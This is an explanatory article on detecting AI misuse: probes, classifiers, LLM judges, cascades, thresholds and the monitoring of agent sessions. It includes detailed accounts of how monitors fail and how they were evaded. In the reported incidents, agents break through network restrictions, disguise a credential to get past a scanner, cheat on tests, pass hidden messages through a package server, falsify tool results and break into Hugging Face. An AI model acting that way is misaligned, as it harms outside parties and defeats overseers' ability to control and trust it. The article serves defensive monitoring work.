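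A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the model's internal state resembles its state on the harmful training examples. Probes don't need much data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained theirs on 3,175 examples to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. But running a probe requires access to the model's activations, so an operator that rents its model can use one only if the supplier provides it. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

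An LLM judge reads a written policy along with the conversation and decides whether the conversation breaks the policy. The operator can change the policy by editing the text. OpenAI recommends this approach when harms are new or subtle, when a policy has few labelled examples, and when an explanation matters more than speed. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

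A larger judge isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two judges on two public moderation datasets. The judge with 120 billion parameters scored 82.9% and 79.3%, and the one with 20 billion scored 82.9% and 79.9%.

### What the detectors cost

| Detector | What it needs | Cost of checking one conversation |
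|---|---|---|
| Rule | The text | Almost nothing |
| Trained classifier | The text, and labelled examples for training | One run of a small model |
| Probe | The main model's activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost nothing, because the main model has already computed the activations |
| LLM judge | The text and a written policy | Up to as much as the conversation itself |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little computation probes need. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

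Suppose the assistant's model costs one cent per conversation, or $10,000 a day. A judge of similar size that read every conversation could add another $10,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that its classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which would be $2,370 a day here. If a probe read everything and sent 5.5% of conversations to the judge, the extra cost would be about $550 a day.

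In this arrangement, called a cascade, a detector that needs little computing power screens all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. OpenAI uses a cascade for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers pick out conversations on these topics and a reasoning model then reviews them. Even so, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches.

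Anthropic's classifiers show how much computation a cascade can save. They are trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples based on a "constitution", or written rules for what to allow and refuse. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Share of live traffic refused |
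|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (the earlier system) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Having the monitor read the prompt and reply together cost 50% more but roughly halved refusals. A reply such as "add the second one slowly" is hard to judge without the prompt.

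Most of the later saving came from screening with less compute. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The small classifier sent about 10% of exchanges to the larger one, so the pair used about 0.43 units per exchange, more than three quarters of it for screening. The probe uses almost no compute and sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, so the new system uses about 0.055 units per exchange. That is roughly the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

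The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older figure was an increase of 19 refusals among 5,000 conversations, and their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%. The cascade with two classifiers refused slightly less than the cascade with the probe. A low refusal rate also doesn't show how often the system was right, because the researchers don't report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful.

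### From short inputs to long ones

A detector can fail when the inputs change, even if the harm it is meant to detect stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and tested them on requests that came with large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | False alarms on harmless long inputs |
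|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
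| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe failed because of dilution. A 200-token request makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token input, so it hardly affects the average. Using only the highest score avoids dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a very high score, an input of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one.

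Kramár and colleagues had more success with a probe that scores overlapping ten-token passages and uses the highest score. This gives a single odd token less influence and prevents a long document from diluting a harmful passage. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Although the passage-based probe solved the problem of length, it still missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's training data included only 41 such conversations. LLM judges weren't always more reliable than the probe. The small Flash Lite missed over half of the long requests, and Flash raised false alarms on 14% of legitimate security questions, about twice the probe's rate.

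The best results came from a cascade in which the probe classified the clear cases and sent fewer than 10% of inputs to Flash. This produced a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Some results also depend on small numbers. For example, the 1.2% false-alarm rate on long inputs represents about ten of 812 prompts. The experiments covered only one kind of misuse and examined only users' inputs, but Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

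### New datasets, languages and products

A detector may still rank texts sensibly in a new setting even when its old threshold no longer fits. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on one safety dataset and tested on three others. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the probes caught most harmful texts but also flagged many harmless ones. The datasets had different rules about what was permissible, which may explain some of the false alarms.

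The same thing happened with live traffic at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. An operator that planned its staffing from the WildChat figure would have hired too many reviewers.

The difference can be far greater when the traffic is specialised. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, has classifiers that send some requests to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw up to 100% of a benchmark's prompts rerouted this way. A flag rate therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the detector.

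Benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Some were noticeably less accurate on the new prompts, possibly because the public ones were in their training data. With only 145 new prompts, chance could move a model's accuracy by up to about eight percentage points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The wording of the instructions also affected some models more than others. Across seven versions, accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B.

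Results across languages are more encouraging. The larger model in *CREST* (2025) did better than other guard models in most of the widely used languages tested, including French, Italian and Portuguese, which it hadn't trained on. The smaller model did nearly as well in less common languages it hadn't trained on as in those it had. The assistant's operator might therefore get useful results from such a guard when users begin writing in Portuguese.

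But recognizing harm requires local knowledge as well as language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) trained guard models on material specific to Southeast Asian cultures. The largest model, trained without general safety data, beat an established guard on general safety prompts and came within 0.6 points of it on replies. Adding general safety data worsened results on local material. More training data can therefore raise a detector's score on a well-known benchmark while making it less useful to the people it serves.

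A carefully written policy may help a detector generalise. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a guard trained only on examples built around explicit rules that still performed well on other safety benchmarks. But its developers tested their own model, as did those of CREST and SEA-Guard, so an operator should repeat the test on its own traffic.

Developers have also built separate guards for chat, for records of agents' actions and for custom policies. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a single model of 0.6 billion parameters with guards of all three kinds. The comparison reduces the guards' different categories to "safe" and "unsafe", which makes the scores comparable but hides disagreements about which harm has occurred.

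### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

Even a detector that works equally well everywhere will have different precision in different systems. If π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the earlier example, the sepsis alert had 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It produced 90 true flags and 19 false ones a day, a precision of 83%. With the same rates, the assistant's classifier produces 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.9%.

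One analyst could check the hospital's 109 flags in a day. If each reviewer checked 200 conversations a day, checking the assistant's 10,089 flags would take about 50 reviewers, and each would find fewer than two harmful conversations a day.

Published test results can conceal this problem because test datasets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. The assistant's classifier would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 94% on a dataset that is half harmful, but an F1 score of only 1.8% on the assistant's own traffic. An operator should therefore look for a detector's recall and false-alarm rate, which it can combine with the base rate of harmful outputs in its own traffic.

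Improving recall hardly changes precision. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. If instead its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, precision would rise to about 8%.

### Adding a second check

The operator could have an LLM judge read everything the classifier flags. Suppose the judge also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. The judge will keep 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 45%, and the reviewers have about 181 conversations to read.

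This works because each detector is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. Those odds are 1 to 9,999 for a random conversation, about 1 to 111 after one flag, and 0.81 to 1 after two. Requiring a third independent flag would raise precision to nearly 99%, but only 73 of the original 100 harmful conversations would be flagged by all three detectors.

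The operator can reduce these losses by lowering the classifier's threshold. If recall is then 99% and the false-alarm rate is 5.5%, the judge would read about 55,000 conversations a day and pass 89 harmful and 550 harmless ones to reviewers. Reviewers would see eight more harmful conversations and 450 more false alarms a day than with the stricter cascade.

In practice, the classifier's and the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A chemistry student's question or a violent scene in a novel may mislead both, especially if they learned from similar examples. Suppose the judge still keeps 81 harmful conversations but repeats more of the classifier's mistakes.

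| Share of the classifier's false alarms that the judge also flags | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, if errors are independent | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be 1% in every row. If it flagged the same conversations as the classifier, it would use compute without adding information. To find out which row applies, the operator can run the judge on 500 of the classifier's known false alarms. It should flag about five if the errors are independent. If it flags 250, the operator needs a different kind of check.

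Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores gave better results than using either alone. But they chose the best weights for each pair on the same test data they used to compare the pairs, which may make the results look better than they are. They also measured the correlation on attempts to obtain harmful information, whereas an operator needs to know how much false alarms overlap in ordinary conversations.

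Their production system provides some evidence on that point. It refused less than 1% of the exchanges that the probe flagged for closer review, so the classifier cleared most of them.

### Setting a threshold from reviewer capacity and the cost of a miss

A detector usually gives each conversation a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Naveed and colleagues note that thresholds and alert priorities depend on a system's goals and context, so there is no standard value. The operator can work out a threshold in six steps.

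1. Count how many conversations people can review. Ten reviewers who each read 200 a day can read 2,000. If they spend 200 of those reviews on random unflagged conversations, to estimate what the detector misses, they have 1,800 left for flags.
2. Turn that number into a limit on false alarms. With 999,900 harmless conversations a day, 1,800 flags correspond to a false-alarm rate of at most 0.18%.
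3. Measure recall and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, using labelled conversations from the operator's own traffic.
4. Set aside any threshold that produces more flags than the reviewers can read.
5. Work out what each further harmful conversation costs to find, and compare that with the cost of missing it.
6. Run the detector without acting on its flags for a week or more, and adjust the threshold if the number of flags is different from the forecast.

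Suppose step three gives the following results for the assistant.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.02% | 50 | 250 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.15% | 75 | 1,575 | 4.8% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,089 | 0.9% |

The reviewers can handle the volume at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.50. To see whether hiring more is worthwhile, suppose each review costs $2. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 1,325 reviews and finds 25 more harmful conversations, at $106 per conversation found. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 adds 8,514 reviews and finds 15 more, at $1,135 each. If the operator puts the cost of a miss at $500, it should stay at 0.80. If it puts the cost at $5,000, it should choose 0.50 and hire about 43 more reviewers, or find a better second check.

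When setting an alarm threshold, operators should weigh a missed output only by the harm that a review could still have prevented. If someone reads a conversation the next day, the user already has the reply, though the review might stop them from getting more help. Severity also matters, so an operator may want a lower threshold for weapons than for insults, with a separate review queue for each.

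The labelled data has to be large enough to measure low false-alarm rates. On 1,000 harmless conversations, a detector with a 0.15% false-alarm rate would probably flag one or two, too few to tell it apart from a detector with a 0.3% rate. On 20,000, it would flag about 30, give or take five or six. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on 33,132 ordinary short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by giving a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of misses, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights apply to rates, not to individual cases, so they don't imply that one false alarm on ordinary traffic is ten times as bad as one miss.

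For the assistant, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 9,999 false alarms, while a rise of ten points in the miss rate adds ten misses. With weights of 50 on the false-alarm rate and 5 on the miss rate, these changes count as equally bad, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. At the hospital, the same changes would add 19 false alarms and ten misses, so under the same weights one miss would count as much as only about two false alarms. An operator that copied the weights from one system to the other would change its priorities without meaning to.

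Kramár and colleagues at first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the detectors missed too many harmful requests. The change cut the passage-based probe's miss rate on short harmful requests from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised its false alarm rate on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7%.

An LLM judge that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no score on which to set a threshold, so the operator has to change its prompt instead. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts for their judge, and none reduced both false alarms and misses. Making the prompt stricter or looser can have the same effect as moving a threshold, but it may not make the judge more accurate.

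The hospital can follow the same six steps. Step three is easier for the hospital because patients' outcomes provide new labels every week, although treatment makes some of those labels misleading. The assistant's operator has to pay people to label conversations, and it first needs to find enough harmful ones.

### Alert fatigue

People who see many false alarms tend to pay less attention to all alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. The sepsis alert flags 130 patients on a typical day, and about 45 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment, so a nurse has good reason to look at each alert. At the 0.50 threshold, only about one in 112 of the conversations flagged for the assistant is harmful, so a reviewer could dismiss every flag without reading it and be right 99% of the time.

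Reviewers' accuracy affects the choice of threshold. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of harmful conversations when the queue is short, but only 70% when it is long and nearly all of it is harmless. At a threshold of 0.80, they would find 71 of the 75 harmful conversations that the detector flags. At 0.50, the detector would flag 90 harmful conversations, but reviewers would find only 63 of them, despite having many more conversations to review.

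The operator can measure reviewers' attention by adding known harmful conversations to the queue. If reviewers miss one in five of these, they are probably missing a similar share of the real ones. Grouping similar flags also helps, because reviewers can then make a single decision when a hundred users paste the same harmless song lyric.

If the detector raises 2,000 flags a day and reviewers can read 1,800, the backlog will reach 6,000 conversations after a month, more than three days' work. An operator could have reviewers read the highest scores first, but then they might never reach the lowest-scoring flags, and the real threshold would be higher than the official one.

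### Blocking, review and action on accounts

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. If a reviewer checks the flag and dismisses it, the reviewer wastes a few minutes and the user never notices. If the software blocks the reply, the user loses an answer, and if the operator closes the account, the user may lose access to months of work.

Blocking is the only one of these responses that can keep a harmful reply from the user, and it works only if the detector finishes before the user reads the reply. Anthropic's newer classifiers check the reply as the model writes it, and a single flag stops the rest of the reply. OpenAI checks images and videos in steps as its models generate them. In other cases, OpenAI runs its reasoning model in the background so users don't have to wait, and can intervene later if the model finds something unsafe.

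Blocking doesn't always require high precision. Anthropic calls Fable 5's safeguards on offensive cybersecurity and biology "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. The company says it sends requests in these areas to a less capable model so that it can release Fable 5's abilities in all other areas sooner. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If the classifiers flag a request, the user may still receive an answer from the less capable model, so a false alarm may inconvenience the user less than a refusal would.

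Users need to know when this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models in a way that users couldn't see. The company apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. When a restriction is hidden, the operator also gets fewer complaints that could reveal false alarms, because a user who gets a worse answer may assume the model is bad.

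Queuing a conversation for review suits cases where context matters and a delay is tolerable. Reviewers' decisions also provide labels for training the next version of the detector, but only for conversations the current version flagged, so they can't teach the new one to recognise what the old one missed.

An operator can consider several conversations when deciding whether to act on an account. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a harmless user with ten conversations has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags. But a toxicologist may ask ten similar questions and get ten false flags for the same reason. The operator should therefore have a person read the conversations before closing an account, particularly if all the flags concern one topic.

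Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. This doesn't mean that harmful use rose as much, because Anthropic also bans people for reasons such as creating an account from an unsupported location. A change in detection or in the number of fake accounts could also have a large effect.

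Appeals give a rough idea of how often such decisions are wrong. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. Anthropic reversed about 4% of the appealed bans, or 0.14% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.14%, since some people who are wrongly banned will switch to another service instead of appealing. To measure it, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans.

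## Monitoring agents that act over many steps

A detector that reads text can catch a harmful reply because the harm is in the text. In the 50,000 conversations a day where the assistant uses tools, the harm may be in its actions. The harm may result from several steps, none of which looks wrong on its own. It may also depend on facts missing from the conversation, such as whether a second copy of a file exists. The sepsis alert is easier to monitor in this respect because each prediction is separate and the software takes no action.

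Checking the final result isn't enough either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the job, so the benchmark scored the run as solved.

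An audit of 2,518 agent runs found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. These figures are rough because two language models made the judgements, and they disagreed more about safety than about anything else.

### A session in which every step passes

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "My drive is full. Make room so I can upload a video this afternoon." The operator checks each step the assistant takes separately.

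| Step | What the assistant does | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the user's files by size | It only reads |
| 2 | Copies a 40 GB photo folder to the user's backup account | The user connected that account |
| 3 | Reads the reply "upload accepted" | The tool reports no error |
| 4 | Moves the original folder to the trash | The user can still restore it |
| 5 | Empties the trash | The user asked for space |
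| 6 | Writes "I've freed up 40 GB, so you can upload your video" | The statement is true and polite |

The backup account had only 15 GB free, so the upload stopped at 15 GB and the user has lost 25 GB of photos. The operator's two deletion rules are sensible separately, but together they let the assistant permanently delete anything in two steps. The first lets it delete what the user can restore, and the second lets it empty the trash when someone needs space.

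A monitor that reads the whole session has good reason to flag it even without knowing that the backup failed, because the assistant permanently deleted files without checking the copy or asking first. To find out whether the user lost anything, the operator has to check the backup account.

### Steps, sessions, accounts and groups

An operator can judge single steps, whole sessions, accounts or groups of agents. The costs below assume that each tool session has 20 steps.

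| Unit | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A refund above the limit | The loss of the photos | 1,000,000 short checks a day |
| Session | The loss of the photos | A harmful task that a user spreads over several days | Reading each session in full, perhaps many times |
| Account | A user who asks for one part of a fraud each day | Several people, or several accounts, working together | Keeping and linking more of each user's private records |
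| Group of agents | Agents that pass information to one another | A harmful act by one agent working alone | Combining records from many sessions and machines |

Smaller units still need to be monitored when larger ones are. A step check is usually the only one fast enough to stop an action. It also identifies the exact action that caused the alarm, whereas an alarm about 500 agents may leave the reviewer with 500 sessions to read.

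A check that runs at every step is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer session. If it has a 0.1% false-alarm rate at each step and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 2% of harmless 20-step sessions and 63% of harmless 1,000-step sessions. An operator that moves from short tasks to long ones therefore has to measure false alarms per session again, even if the detector hasn't changed.

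### Monitors that read the whole session

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much seeing earlier steps helps a monitor. They built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In others, a tool result such as an email contains a planted instruction. They compared monitors at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

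They also asked whether the first flag came at a useful time, which they defined as between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the harmful goal. The following results are for Gemma 4, one of the models they used as a monitor.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Split-up tasks flagged | Flagged at a useful moment | Planted instructions flagged | Flagged at a useful moment |
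|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current action alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The session so far, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The session so far, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations selected from the session so far | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Monitors were clearly better at catching split-up tasks when they could see the earlier steps. But the question they were asked mattered just as much. In the second test, the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored. A monitor that reacted to the wording of those instructions flagged these transcripts too, and its false-alarm rate was at least 63% at every threshold. The same monitor worked very well once its prompt asked about the agent's action.

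Nearly all the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In another test, the agent refused as soon as the harmful part arrived, but with most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of those sessions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads a model's internal states, also identifies the main difficulty as wrongly stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing.

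These results come from artificial transcripts, all completed by one model. The timing figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose thresholds using the test data. Setting them on separate data lowered the timing scores for split-up tasks by about 12 points on average. A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the assistant, because its 50,000 daily tool sessions would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day.

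### How often to read, and when to make the agent wait

A monitor that rereads the whole growing record after every step repeats much of its reading. In a 20-step session with 150 kB of distinct text, it would read about 2 MB, roughly as much as the agent's own model reads. Reading after every fifth step would cut this to 450 kB, but in the photo session the monitor would first read the record just after the assistant had emptied the trash.

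*Agent Safety From Within* describes scoring a session after each step, using only what has happened so far, so a monitor can raise an alarm during the session. In one of its test cases, a patient asks an agent to optimise a neural implant, and the agent changes three stimulation settings without permission. An alarm before the first change would be much more useful than one in the next day's report.

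The operator can also make the assistant wait before irreversible actions while a monitor reads the session so far. Suppose 2% of the million daily steps are irreversible and the session at that point averages 100 kB. The monitor would read 2 GB a day, compared with 100 GB if it reread the session after every step. But someone has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and an agent that writes its own programs may find one that isn't on the list.

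A monitor can start even earlier by reviewing the agent's plan. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts a monitor to give a proposed sequence of steps a suspicion score from 0 to 100, even if each step looks reasonable on its own. That might catch a plan to delete the photos and empty the trash, but the full backup account became relevant only after the upload began.

### Finding the mistake in a long record

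After an alarm, someone has to work out where the session went wrong. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, give two reasons why this is hard. The evidence about one step may be scattered across the record, and a failed session often contains several errors, some of which were harmless or repaired by the agent. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that a language model asked to find errors in a full record may mistake harmless exploration for an error or focus too much on the final answer.

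Rahman and colleagues measured how well models find the first mistake in an agent's run. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on which step it was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then gave 1,423 runs to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model found more than 26.8% of first mistakes in software engineering or 32.3% in computer use.

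Those runs averaged about 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The models did much better than chance but were still wrong in most cases, and they did worse on longer runs. Newer models may do better. The researchers discarded the few runs on which the annotators couldn't agree, which probably made the test slightly easier.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at a task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use benchmark, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. An operator that can afford to label its own sessions might therefore get more from a small specialised monitor than from a larger general one.

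The same data show why reviewers shouldn't sample isolated steps. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Errors cluster, so a randomly chosen bad step is often a consequence of an earlier error. Reading only the last step doesn't work either, because 84.1% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that looked correct.

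Other test sets measure different things, so their scores aren't interchangeable. *TRAIL* (2025) covers every error in a record. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it has 148 traces with 841 marked errors. *FALAT* (2026) uses 184 failed runs in which people marked the one decisive step and the agent responsible for it. It also counts answers within a few steps of the right one, which is sensible for an analyst who only needs to know where to start reading.

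*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests whether reference data, a standard tool for narrow systems, helps with agents. It covers ten kinds of fault in 275 traces from systems with several agents. Giving the detector a matching reference trace improved its results by up to 55 percentage points when the agent had exceeded the amount of text it could handle. The reference trace also helped with some delays and misdirected requests, but not with judging whether an agent had bypassed a safety rule.

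### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when employees used a model that could work on one problem for days. In one case, someone asked it to improve a public benchmark and post the results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a way past its network restrictions and then posted there. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

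In another case, a scanner recognised a login credential in one of the model's actions and blocked the model. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and told the user that it was doing so. Checking each action for that credential would have let the second attempt through, but a monitor that read both attempts would have detected that the model was getting round the block.

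OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This suits a model that works for hours, because a short pause delays it only slightly. But a user who wants the job finished may not be the best judge of whether the model has gone too far.

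To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but doesn't give a number. It rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. Its severity depends on whether the operator judges the attempt or the result.

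OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected it.

### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that its agents might have broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. Some of the test's tasks appear to be impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat.

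The agents found that an internal server for software packages let them leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

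The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no wider response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
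| July 5 | The package server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | – |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began to stop the test at 17:37 |
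| July 20 | OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen | The companies connected their investigations |

OpenAI's tools raised an alarm in June, two weeks before the attack. Agents taking a hacking test can be expected to scan networks, which may have made that alarm easier to dismiss. After a second alarm on July 5, responders repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise that agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. By July 8, the agents had found another way to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

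Each company also had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see an intruder but couldn't identify it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know they concerned a break-in elsewhere. The matching credentials linked the two sets of evidence a week after the attack ended.

A group-level monitor could have flagged any message between these agents, because they should never have exchanged any. The harder part would have been recognising entries on a package server as messages. The unusual number of entries might have prompted someone to look, since METR counted 1.2 million that belonged to the message board. The operator could also have watched more closely the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved, since these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

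### Reading the records afterwards

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% also contained tool results that the agent had falsified, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

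OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The companies may be describing different sets of runs, but an operator shouldn't assume that an agent's transcript accurately records what the agent did. An independent record helps only if the agent can't alter that record too.

Six days wasn't nearly enough for three people to read everything, so METR used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to help. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR still thinks it couldn't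 have done the investigation in that time without them.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of models that its employees used for coding, and paid less attention to research tests. It now aims to monitor reasoning and actions wherever a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

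Under this rule, staff who are unsure stop the test by default, whereas on June 27 they let it continue after an investigation. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given test at once, and to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one machine to having wide access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a response within an hour could have made a large difference.

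OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This claim covers a single case that the company already understood well, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so no outside party has checked this claim or the account of the missed alarms.

### Which narrow-system checks still work

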